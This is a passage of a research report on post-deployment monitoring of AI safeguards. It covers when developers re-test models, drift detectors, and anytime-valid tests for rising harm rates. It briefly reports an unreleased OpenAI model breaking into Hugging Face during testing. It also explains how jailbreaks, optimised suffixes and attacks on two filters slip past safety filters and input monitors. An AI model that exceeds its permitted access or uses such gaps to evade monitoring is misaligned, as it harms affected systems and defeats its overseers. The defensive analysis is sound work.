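Anthropic's Risk Report has no such exemption, so an unnoticed change would at least come up for review within six months. The report must discuss how effective the safeguards are, which should lead Anthropic to ask whether old test results still hold. But six months is much longer than the 3-week interval for testing against new attacks in the earlier example, and much longer than attackers need to share a working prompt.

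Anthropic relies on other work to find new attacks sooner. Its policy commits it to attacking its own systems to test them ("red-teaming"), gathering intelligence about threats, and paying outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system, completed in October 2026, meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic compared the system with participants in reward programmes that ran from April to September, testing both on its biological weapons classifiers. Such testing could reveal that a filter has become easier to get around even if the model behind it is the same.

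Anthropic set the system's goal only for chemical and biological weapons. The system also gives Anthropic little information about what ordinary users ask for. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't guarantee the strength of its safeguards against attackers who keep adapting.

OpenAI's framework has a weaker equivalent. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it reviews whether they are sufficient. An attack like the one in the example would trigger this review if someone noticed it. Constantin reports that since August 2026 OpenAI has also monitored Astra's activity whenever it uses tools, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Such monitoring can let OpenAI respond to a new pattern of use without waiting for a scheduled test.

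Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to revise its safeguards and safety arguments after release, but its trigger for a new risk assessment is still a change in capability. SB 53 applies to the new attack only if it leads to a critical safety incident, when the harm may already have happened. The quarterly summaries don't help much because they cover the developer's own use of its models, not the public's.

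NIST's guidance comes closest to describing the problem of drifting inputs. A company that follows it carefully would monitor how people use its system and decide in advance what would require another test, but a company that evaluates its system once a year could also claim to follow it.

### Why developers use capability triggers

One good reason to focus on capability is that a capability test can support a worst-case claim. If a model can't help with a biological weapon, no user can get that help from it, however common or cleverly worded the requests become.

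Developers also know when they have trained a new model, so they can test it before anyone outside the company uses it, but a change among users may take weeks to detect. If a harm is sudden and can't be undone, a test before release may be the only one early enough to prevent it.

A developer may learn little by repeating a capability test on an unchanged model, even if the test takes weeks of expert work, and might learn more by spending the same money on testing its safeguards against new attacks. Anthropic's experience with the three-month rule also suggests that a strict calendar can make each test worse.

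These arguments are strongest when the model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that, in the areas its framework tracks, it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because their abilities were limited. That reasoning no longer applies to Astra in cybersecurity. OpenAI found that, with the right tools and access, the model can discover unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

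Once a model can do something dangerous, the case for releasing it depends on its training to refuse, its filters and the developer's control over who has access. How well these safeguards work depends on what attackers try. The detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged began missing far more jailbreaks within nine months, although nobody had made any model more capable. A rule that requires new evaluations only when the model changes therefore becomes less useful as the model becomes more dangerous.

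Even an unchanged model's capabilities can be hard to determine. Someone may connect the model to new tools or find a better way to prompt it, and an earlier test may have missed some of what it could do.

Capability triggers can also go off late, because the developer has to recognise that its model has crossed the threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites, as one reason for strengthening OpenAI's safeguards, an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

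Anthropic has had trouble judging whether it has met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The evaluation organisation METR, which had access to unpublished data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had already acknowledged that it noticed a past acceleration only after it happened.

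A developer could keep using capability triggers to decide when to retest what a model can do, and add separate triggers for retesting its safeguards. For example, it could retest a filter every month and whenever a new method gets past it, and run tests on a fresh sample of ordinary conversations every few months. A new model would move the next tests to an earlier date.

### What a published evaluation tells an outsider

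All of these rules rely on people being able to tell which model an evaluation describes. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, examined whether they can by reviewing the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them for others.

The audit looked for a "chain of custody" between the evaluated model and the one that users receive. A complete chain would require a provider to identify the exact version it evaluated and let customers see, through the API, which version is answering them. The provider would also have to explain when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or limits the conclusions that the old evaluation can support. None of the 13 providers documented all of this publicly.

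The finding concerns public documents, so it doesn't show that providers lack internal records. Some providers may also publish part of the chain. A regulator or a large customer may be able to obtain the rest, but most readers of a system card can't.

To show why this matters, the researchers also tested some deployed systems and found that behaviour could vary between services offering the same model, DeepSeek V3, and between languages within a single service. They also repeated fixed tests over 30 days to look for changes, and examined responses that steered users towards something safer without refusing outright. The variation could have come from the model, a hidden prompt, a filter or the way a provider ran the system. The researchers couldn't tell which, because no public information linked the services to a particular evaluated version.

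Suppose a company chooses the model in the running example because the developer has published a harm rate of 10 per 100,000. Six months later, the company grades 200,000 of its own conversations and finds 40 harmful responses, or 20 per 100,000. At the published rate, it would expect to find about 20 harmful responses, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

The company's staff may be asking about more sensitive subjects than the people in the developer's test, but the model, its filters or the grader may also differ. The company can't calculate the staleness error without ruling out those other differences. It could act on its own figure of 20, but it wouldn't know whether to change how its staff use the model or ask the provider to restore an earlier version.

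If the company gets an open-weight model from a hosting provider, the model's developer may have evaluated it with a different system prompt or with a filter that the host doesn't use. The result may then be accurate for the developer's service but a poor guide to the host's.

An outsider should therefore treat a published result as evidence about one version on the date of the test. If a provider offers fixed, dated versions, a customer can choose one and record its name, the system prompt and the filter settings with every test. A customer with enough bargaining power can also ask for a contract requiring notice before any of these change. If the provider refuses, checking for unannounced changes can help.

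Even a complete chain of custody wouldn't reveal a change in the inputs, because the audit's third requirement covers only changes in the system's behaviour. To judge how long the result will stay valid, an outsider would also need to know when the developer collected the test inputs, what kinds of requests they contained and how the mix of requests has changed since.

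## Detecting change in the inputs

A developer can detect a change in the mix of requests without grading any responses. Monitors that look only at requests are practical to run every day, so their alarms can prompt the developer to run a scheduled test early. However, the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) points out that such monitors detect change more reliably than they detect harm.

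### Comparing old and new prompts

Most methods first use a neural network to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A two-sample test then checks whether two sets of prompts, such as those from the week of the evaluation and those from this week, differ by more than chance would explain.

One common test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If k is a measure of the similarity between two embeddings, then

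MMD² = average k within the old set + average k within the new set − 2 × average k between the sets

When both sets come from the same distribution, prompts are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set an alarm threshold, the developer pools the prompts, splits them at random many times, and picks a value that random splits rarely exceed. MMD can detect new subjects, languages and writing styles that nobody listed in advance. It can miss changes that barely affect the embedding, such as a few altered words that get a request past a safety filter.

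*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a test that learns from the data which features distinguish two samples. The developer labels each prompt as old or new, trains a classifier on part of the data, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so accuracy stays near 50%. If accuracy is higher, the prompts the classifier most confidently labels as new show what has changed. The change may be trivial, such as people mentioning this year's date, and a classifier that is too simple can miss changes that did occur.

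*MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) introduced a score for comparing machine-written text with human writing, which also works for comparing old and new prompts. The method embeds both sets of texts, clusters them together, and calculates the share of each set in each cluster. It then measures how far each set's shares are from various weighted averages of the two, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means identical shares. The score falls when new kinds of prompt appear or old kinds disappear, but changes within a cluster don't affect it.

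Random variation between samples also lowers the score. In the WildChat study, Seegmiller and Preum found that random samples of 1,000 prompts each from the whole collection scored 0.96, while prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average. A developer should therefore compare each score with the score for two random samples from the same period.

### How a small change can hide a large rise in harm

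Suppose 1% of requests to the chat model in the running example start using a new jailbreak that always works. The harm rate rises by about 1,000 per 100,000, which is a hundred times the tested rate of 10. Suppose instead that a school term begins, and homework questions replace 30% of requests without changing the harm rate. The table shows how each measure would respond if the new requests were completely unlike the old ones.

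| | Jailbreak in 1% of requests | Homework in 30% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate per 100,000 | 10 → 1,010 | 10 → 10 |
| MMD², compared with a complete change of traffic | 0.01% | 9% |
| Best possible classifier accuracy | 50.5% | 65% |
| Prompts needed to test the classifier | 86,000 | 90 |
| MAUVE score, without sampling error | 0.999 | 0.58 |

MMD² is proportional to the square of the share that changed. The best classifier's accuracy is 50% plus half that share. If a is the accuracy above 50% and n is the number of test prompts, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the chance of an alarm, with a 5% false alarm rate, is

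Φ((a√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − a²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the n needed for a 90% chance. The MAUVE scores use the method's usual scaling constant of 5. The jailbreak lowers the score by only 0.001, far less than the 0.04 that chance accounted for in the WildChat samples.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because a monitor that reacts to every 1% change would raise a false alarm every weekend. Harmless surges are common. A physics course's chatbot, described in *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026), received 92 requests on the day of an exam, compared with a peak of 19 in the first half of the month. Input distance alone therefore cannot show whether a model is still safe.

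### Counting topics and users

If a developer knows which requests are risky, counting them can detect a change with fewer prompts than measuring overall distance. When sensitive requests grow from 1% to 3% in the running example, a classifier test needs about 21,000 test prompts for a 90% chance of an alarm. Comparing the number of sensitive requests takes about 840 prompts from each period. But a count misses changes within a category, such as a new way of asking the same dangerous question.

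The developer also needs a way to notice subjects it did not think to count. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A model summarises each conversation, and the system then groups similar summaries and titles each group. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, it recovered the right category 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic used the system to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, a pattern that could not be seen in any single conversation.

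Microsoft uses fixed categories instead. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each request to an office assistant on 21 attributes, such as purpose, tone and length. The system compares the share of requests with each label to the shares in a test set. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means they match no better than if they had been randomly reshuffled. An old, hand-made set of Excel tasks scored only 0.284.

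A synthetic set that matched real traffic scored 0.917. The assistant's accuracy was rated 3.71 out of 5 on that set and 4.29 on the old one. The old inputs probably made the assistant look better than it was, although synthetic requests might also be harder for other reasons.

Counting the users in each group can help explain a change in the inputs. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and also sampled conversations from all new users. In the wider sample, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations. Individual users' habits changed much less, so most of this natural drift came from differences between later and earlier users.

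A developer that tracks accounts by age and country would notice such a change early. If it also knows each group's harm rate, it can update the average harm rate without a new test, as long as people in each group still ask for the same things. Counting users by group does not detect attackers whose accounts look ordinary or changes in what existing users ask for.

### Changes in a safety filter's scores

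A safety filter already gives each request a score, so a developer can compare this week's scores with those from the time of the evaluation. For any score, the developer can calculate the share of requests at or below it in each set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference between the two shares at any score. If 10% of requests used to score above 0.5 and 25% do now, the statistic is at least 0.15.

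Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a KS monitor on four filters. In each of 800 runs, a filter scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, most of them harmful. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. The table shows the average number of prompts after the change before the monitor raised an alarm.

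| Filter | Paraphrased requests | Singlish | Long prompts | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The suffixes are strings of text that an algorithm adds to a harmful request to make DeBERTa misclassify it. Of the changes tested, they took the longest to detect with DeBERTa and the least time with Llama Guard, so a developer should calibrate the monitor separately for each filter. In 694 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. In the other runs, it gave a false alarm.

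Leong constructed all of these changes, and they were far more abrupt than most real drift because every prompt after each change came from the new set. The long prompts are a poor test of hidden harmful requests because the software cut them to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two thirds of them.

In a simulation where only some prompts changed, at least 20% had to change for the KS monitor to detect it 80% of the time. A cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a change in 4% of prompts, the smallest share Leong tried, but took about 930 prompts to do so. Neither result suggests that a score monitor would quickly detect a change in 1% of prompts.

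Ordinary variety in prompts also set off false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and code, the KS monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

A score monitor is weakest against attacks that fool the filter. Leong tested 22 prompts that had made DeBERTa score harmful requests as safe, and the monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing two filters' scores on each prompt and flagging disagreements worked better. Of 49 attacks that DeBERTa scored as safe, this method flagged 37 when the second filter was Llama Guard and 46 when it was Text-Moderation. An attacker with access to both filters can sometimes fool both. In a test on two versions of one filter, an attack did so on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored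 as harmful.

Leong also tried to make the filters' decisions reliable again after an alarm, without new labels. He used conformal prediction, which lets a filter answer "safe", "harmful" or both, with a target of including the correct label 90% of the time. After an alarm, the method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. On the public jailbreaks, this raised how often DeBERTa's answers included the correct label by 16 points, to 98.5%. For the other three filters, the gain was at most 7.5 points, because their full embeddings made old and new prompts so easy to tell apart that no old example seemed relevant.

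Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers raised the share from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard, and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure how often the filters returned "both". That answer always includes the correct label but doesn't help anyone decide whether to block a request.

### Separate monitors for high-risk subsets

A change that is small in overall traffic can be large within a risky subset. *DriftGuard*, a system for moderating toxic comments that shares its name with the multi-device training system described earlier, therefore monitors several signals. It measures overall change in the text, the rate of attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, the level of toxicity it predicts, and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed. The system updates the classifier when any signal crosses its threshold.

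In a test of natural drift, the researchers compared comments from 2017 with earlier ones in Civil Comments, a public collection. The overall distance between the two sets was 0.0775, far below its threshold of 0.30. But identity attacks rose by 3.25 percentage points and missed toxic comments rose by 1.23 points, both well above their thresholds of 0.5 points.

A second test deliberately changed the inputs by applying a classifier trained on one dataset to another, DynaHate, which people had written to fool such classifiers. The share of toxic comments it missed rose by 13.1 points, but the overall distance was 0.28, still just under its threshold.

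The global monitor raised no alarm in either test partly because of its threshold, since a threshold of 0.05 would have triggered one in both. On Civil Comments, the signals that crossed their thresholds relied on human labels. The classifier's uncertainty and predicted toxicity, which need no labels, hardly changed. These results support monitoring risky subsets, but a developer without labels would need a separate classifier to identify them.

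For the chat model, suppose such a classifier recognises the jailbreak requests as sensitive. Jailbreak requests and the existing sensitive requests each make up 1% of traffic, so half of the sensitive requests are now jailbreaks. A second classifier, trained to tell earlier sensitive requests from current ones, could reach 75% accuracy, and about 30 test prompts would be enough for a 90% chance of an alarm, instead of 86,000. If the first classifier mistakes the jailbreak requests for everyday ones, the subset monitor will miss them too.

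### Using alarms to direct sampling

A developer could compare current traffic with both a fixed window of the inputs used in the evaluation and a moving window of traffic from the last few weeks. The fixed window helps detect slow changes. For example, if the share of sensitive requests starts at 1% and grows by 0.1 percentage points a week, each week looks much like the one before, but the share reaches 3% after 20 weeks. Once current traffic always differs from the evaluation inputs, the moving window makes sudden changes easier to notice.

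Both comparisons need a seasonal baseline, such as the same weeks of the previous year. The developer can run the monitor on a year of past traffic and set thresholds that would have produced a manageable number of alarms. Besides these general monitors, the developer should count requests on each subject where the model has a high harm rate and track disagreements between two filters.

When an alarm goes off, the developer should sample the requests that changed and grade the model's responses to them, instead of treating the whole evaluation as invalid. Suppose a new group of requests makes up 1% of traffic, and the developer finds 20 harmful responses among 1,000 from that group. The group then adds about 20 harmful responses per 100,000 to the overall rate, raising it from about 10 to about 30. A random sample of 1,000 responses from all traffic would include only about ten from the group,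 and there is an 82% chance that none of those ten would be harmful.

Ruling out harm in a large group takes more work. If the developer grades 1,000 homework conversations and finds no harm, the true rate in homework conversations could still be as high as 300 per 100,000, at 95% confidence. Since homework makes up 30% of traffic, it could account for as many as 90 harmful conversations per 100,000 overall. If the developer grades 30,000 homework conversations and finds no harm, that overall limit falls to 3 per 100,000.

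### Privacy limits and traffic nobody stores

Privacy rules can hide the small groups of conversations that a safety team most needs to find. Clio leaves clusters with too few conversations or accounts out of its summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum size. If an attacker used a jailbreak in 50 chats from a single account, the cluster would meet that minimum but still be left out because it came from only one account. Lowering the minimums would make it easier to expose private information, so looking for rare attacks may require a separate process with stricter access controls.

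Microsoft's labelling system avoids this problem by running inside the live service, so only the labels leave it and no one has to read the requests. However, none of its 21 attributes measures harm or signs of a jailbreak. A developer that keeps only labels also can't count how many earlier requests fall into a category it adds later.

Other traffic is missing altogether. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business and API customers from their published results. The main sample in *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, leaves out educational institutions and data covered by Microsoft's EU storage restrictions. A monitor using that sample would miss the start of a school term and any new misuse by students.

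If a developer is not allowed to store conversations, it can run the monitor as requests arrive and keep only daily counts and filter scores. It can also give business customers the monitor to run on their own systems and ask them to report alarms. If a customer refuses, the developer has no evidence about how that customer's inputs are changing, and should state that its evaluation result does not cover those inputs.

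## Detecting a rise in the rate of harmful behaviour

A developer can check whether a model handles changed inputs safely by running an outcome monitor, which grades a random sample of real responses as they come in and tests whether the harm rate has passed a limit. Even a large surge of harmless homework questions won't set off the monitor, but it can quickly detect a small, dangerous change. In the earlier example, a jailbreak appears in 1% of requests, and a classifier needs about 86,000 prompts to detect it. With an outcome monitor, about seven of 700 graded responses would be harmful, compared with fewer than one expected without the jailbreak.

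Most rises are much smaller than that, and the developer has to watch for them for months without mistaking chance for change.

### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test keeps false alarms below a chosen rate only if the developer looks at the data once, after collecting a preset number of responses. Suppose the developer grades a new sample every week and raises an alarm whenever the harm rate is significantly above 10 per 100,000 at the 1% level. If the true rate stays at 10 per 100,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%. At the more common 5% level, it is 93%.

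Pooling all the responses so far and retesting the total each week slows the growth in false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this by simulating tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They calculated a lower limit for the chance of heads that should be too high in only 10% of runs. It met that standard when they checked it once per run, but when they checked it repeatedly as the tosses came in, the share of runs in which it had been too high at least once quickly passed 10%.

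The developer could divide the permitted error among the tests, for example by running each of 52 weekly tests at a level of 0.02%. But each test would then need much stronger evidence, and the guarantee would end after a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried a correction that gives each successive test a smaller share of the error, so that the guarantee lasts indefinitely. Its limits were less precise than those from a method based on betting at every sample size they considered.

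### A running bet against the acceptable rate

An anytime-valid test keeps its false alarm guarantee even if the developer checks it after every response. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) reviews how to build such tests as a series of bets. The developer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets, one response at a time, that the harm rate is above an acceptable limit, ε. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this formula for the wealth after t responses:

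Mₜ = [1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)] × [1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)] × … × [1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)]

Here zᵢ is 1 if response i is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The stake, λᵢ, must be at least 0 and less than 1/ε, and the developer must choose it before seeing the grade for response i.

If the harm rate is at or below ε, every bet is fair or worse, so the expected wealth never exceeds $1, whatever the stakes. The chance of ever reaching $100 is then at most 1%. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching $100 would end with more than $1 on average. Ville's inequality gives the general rule:

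P(Mₜ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A developer who raises an alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, no matter how long the monitor runs.

In the running example, ε is 10 per 100,000, and the best stake for detecting a doubling is 1. Each harmful response then doubles the wealth, and each harmless one reduces it by 0.01%. Over 100,000 responses, the small losses divide the wealth by about 22,000. Ten harmful responses multiply it by 1,024, which leaves $0.05. Twenty multiply it by about a million, which leaves $48. After 120,000 responses, 24 of them harmful, the wealth is $103 and the developer raises an alarm.

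### How many responses it takes to detect a doubling

The average number of responses before a correct alarm is roughly

log(1/α) / G

where log is the natural logarithm and G is the expected evidence per response, meaning the average change in the logarithm of the wealth. When the harm rate has doubled to 20 per 100,000,

G = 0.0002 × log 2 + 0.9998 × log 0.9999 ≈ 0.0001386 − 0.0001000 = 0.0000386

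The logarithm of 100 is 4.605, and 4.605/0.0000386 is about 120,000 responses.

*Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) derives this formula for very small α. *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting* (2026) proves a similar result for tests that compare two samples without knowing either distribution, and shows that no other valid test of that kind can do better in the limit. At α = 1%, the formula slightly underestimates the average, because the last harmful response can raise the wealth past $100, to almost $200. The exact average is between 119,000 and 137,000, and the standard deviation across runs is almost 90,000.

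These figures assume a perfect grader. Suppose the grader catches every harmful response but also wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 1,000. When the harm rate doubles, the rate of flagged responses rises only from about 110 to 120 per 100,000. The best stake is now smaller, and the expected evidence is

G = 0.0012 × log(120/110) + 0.9988 × log(0.9988/0.9989) ≈ 0.00010441 − 0.00009999 = 0.00000442

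The developer now needs about 1.04 million responses (4.605/0.00000442). At 10,000 graded responses a day, the average delay grows from 12 days to 104.

| New harm rate per 100,000 (old rate 10) | Perfect grader | Grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 430,000 | 4.1 million |
| 20 | 120,000 | 1.04 million |
| 30 | 36,000 | 270,000 |
| 50 | 11,000 | 71,000 |

People can recover most of this loss with little work by checking the flagged responses. Among 120,000 responses, the grader would flag about 144, of which 24 would be harmful. If people check all 144 and use only the confirmed cases in the bet, the developer again needs 120,000 responses. If the grader also misses a fifth of harmful responses, both before and after the change, the developer needs about 150,000.

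Without human checks, a grader update that raised false flags from 100 to 110 per 100,000 would look exactly like a doubling of harm.

### Harmful and benign shifts

So far, the developer has treated the old harm rate as known. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor for the more realistic case in which the developer estimates that rate from a sample. They also wanted the monitor to ignore benign shifts, which change the inputs without making the model noticeably worse.

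The developer first grades a baseline sample and calculates an upper limit, U, for the old rate. As new responses arrive, the developer calculates a lower limit, Lₜ, for the average rate since monitoring began. This limit is anytime-valid, so it holds at every moment at once with high probability. The developer raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + tolerance

where the tolerance is the largest increase that the developer is willing to ignore. If each limit has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The proof assumes that the responses are independent and that the loss has a fixed maximum, but it does not restrict how the inputs change. The method needs true labels, which may arrive late.

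In one test, the researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images in several ways. They counted a 10-point rise in errors as harmful. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In another test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

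When harm is rare, uncertainty about the old rate can greatly increase the number of new responses needed to detect a rise. OpenAI bases its estimates of real harm rates on at least about 200,000 conversations per model. In the running example, a sample of that size would contain about 20 harmful responses, and the upper limit U would be 17.3 per 100,000, only slightly below the doubled rate of 20 per 100,000. Even with no tolerance and a perfect grader, the developer would need about 2.7 million new responses to detect the doubling. A baseline of 2 million responses would lower U to 12 per 100,000 and the number of new responses needed to about 240,000. A pre-release forecast can't adequately replace a large baseline, since the median forecast by Williams and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.5.

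The developer can avoid the baseline problem by choosing an absolute limit, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow. With a limit of 15 per 100,000, detecting a rise to 20 takes about 610,000 responses, however uncertain the old rate was.

A monitor that averages the harm rate over its whole history reacts more slowly to changes the longer it has been running. If the rate is 10 for six months and then jumps to 20, the average takes another six months to reach 15.

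### Shifts of unknown size and timing

Timans and colleagues test whether the current harm rate, rather than the average since the start, is above the limit. Their false alarm guarantee applies when the harm rate, given everything observed so far, never exceeds ε. It doesn't require independent responses and makes no assumption about whether a change is sudden or gradual. The developer still needs a true label for each response.

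The size of the rise matters for the choice of stake. With a stake of 1, the wealth tends to grow only if the harm rate is above 14.4 per 100,000, so the bet in the running example could easily never detect a rise to 13. Timans and colleagues therefore adjust the stake as evidence comes in. If m is the average of past grades and s² is their variance, the stake is

λ = (m − ε) / (s² + (m − ε)²)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1/(2ε). This approximates the stake that makes the wealth grow fastest. In the running example, it would settle at 0.5 after a doubling, instead of the ideal 1, so detection would take about 150,000 responses even if the developer knew the new average from the start.

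The researchers tested the method on a model that classifies land use from satellite images. The model was trained on 11 years of data and then classified images from the next five. They set the limit at a 10% error rate and allowed at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. The running bet raised alarms sooner than the other methods with a false alarm guarantee. Tracking the average error rate was faster, but it rejected some settings of the model before their true error rate passed the limit. A 10% error rate is a thousand times the harm rate in the running example, so 2,000 observations were enough for this test but would be far too few for a chat model.

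A bet also loses money while the harm rate has not risen. With a fixed stake of 1 and a harm rate of 10, a million responses would shrink the wealth so much that detecting a later doubling of the rate would take almost 800,000 extra responses. Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by using only recent observations, but this makes false alarms more likely.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a general way to keep starting new bets, so that old losses don't delay the detection of a recent change. The method guarantees a minimum average time to a false alarm instead of limiting the chance of ever having one. If the developer starts a new $1 bet every week and raises an alarm when any bet reaches $100, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks. At 10,000 graded responses a day, losses before the change would delay detection by an average of about three days at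 worst. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods which limit the chance of any false alarm often take longer to detect a change. For a service that will run for years, one false alarm every two years is probably acceptable in exchange for faster detection.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Human labels are accurate but expensive, and model labels are cheap but can be biased. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them. A model labels a large sample, and people label a small one that the model also labels. The estimated harm rate is

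η × (model's rate on the large sample) + (people's rate on the small sample) − η × (model's rate on the small sample)

The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the model. If the model flags too many responses, it does so in both samples, and the errors cancel on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the model is inaccurate, provided that the human labels are correct and both samples come from the same traffic. Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, which keeps its false alarm guarantee.

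The researchers tested the method on a small language model answering multiple-choice questions. Each step had one response with a true label and 15 with labels from another model. After step 200, they introduced questions that the small model was likely to get wrong, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor using only the true labels did so at about step 530. When GPT-4.1 supplied the model labels and the monitor adjusted η during the run, the alarm came at step 450. They allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is much higher than most developers would accept, and a lower chance would have delayed all the alarms.

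The gain from adding the grader's labels would probably be small for rare harms. If the grader catches every harmful response, its labels can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most the share of its flags that are correct. In the running example, only 20 of 120 flags are correct after the harm rate doubles, so even unlimited grader labels would reduce the variance by at most a sixth. The combined estimate can also take a wider range of values than an ordinary label, which makes the lower limit less precise and could cancel out the gain. For rare harms, people's time is better spent checking flagged responses than labeling random ones.

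### Grading high-risk traffic more often

In the running example, sensitive requests make up 1% of traffic but produce half of the harmful responses. A developer can save money by grading them more often than everyday requests and correcting for the difference. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, show how to do this within a running bet. If the developer grades response i with probability qᵢ, each factor in the formula for the wealth becomes

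1 + λᵢ(Lᵢzᵢ/qᵢ − ε)

where Lᵢ is 1 if the developer grades the response and 0 if not. A harmful response that had a one in ten chance of being graded counts as ten. On average, the weighted count equals the true one, so the false alarm guarantee still holds. Every response must have some chance of being graded, and the developer must set that chance before seeing the grade.

Xu and colleagues show that the best grading rate for a type of request is approximately proportional to the standard deviation of its labels. When harm is rare, that standard deviation is close to the square root of the harm rate. The harm rates for sensitive and everyday requests are 505 and 5 per 100,000, and the square root of 505/5 is about 10. The developer could therefore grade every response to a sensitive request and one in ten responses to everyday requests.

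Suppose the sensitive share of requests then grows from 1% to 3%, which doubles the overall harm rate. With the best stake, about 0.62, a harmful response multiplies the wealth by 1.62 if the request was sensitive and by 7.24 if it was an everyday one. The expected evidence per incoming response is

0.03 × 0.00505 × log 1.62 + 0.97 × 0.1 × 0.00005 × log 7.24 − 0.0000624 ≈ 0.0000207

Detection takes about 223,000 incoming responses, but the developer grades only 12.7% of them, or about 28,000. That is less than a quarter of the 120,000 it would have to grade with random sampling.

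The saving depends on where the new harm occurs. If the mix of requests stayed the same and the overall rate doubled because responses to everyday requests became harmful more often, the developer would have to grade about 87,000 responses. Targeting also makes false flags more damaging, because each one on an everyday request counts ten times, which is another reason to have people check the flags.

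Xu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on image classification, where it needed fewer labels than random sampling. They suggest using it to set the thresholds of safety filters for language models, but did not test that. Their guarantee covers only traffic that doesn't change. The reweighting does not require stable traffic, so it also works in a bet designed to detect change.

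### Monitors that need no new labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the true labels with a second model's predictions of where the first model will make large errors. They use old labeled data to choose a cutoff score that separates large errors from small ones, and raise an alarm when the share of inputs above that cutoff has clearly grown. The false alarm guarantee holds only if inputs with small errors but high scores are no more common after release than in the old data, which a developer can't check without new labels.

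The method detected 83% of the harmful artificial shifts in four datasets, and 11% of its alarms were false. In a test on census data, models trained in one US state predicted incomes in other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts in this test, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Neither test involved events as rare as harmful responses from a chat model.

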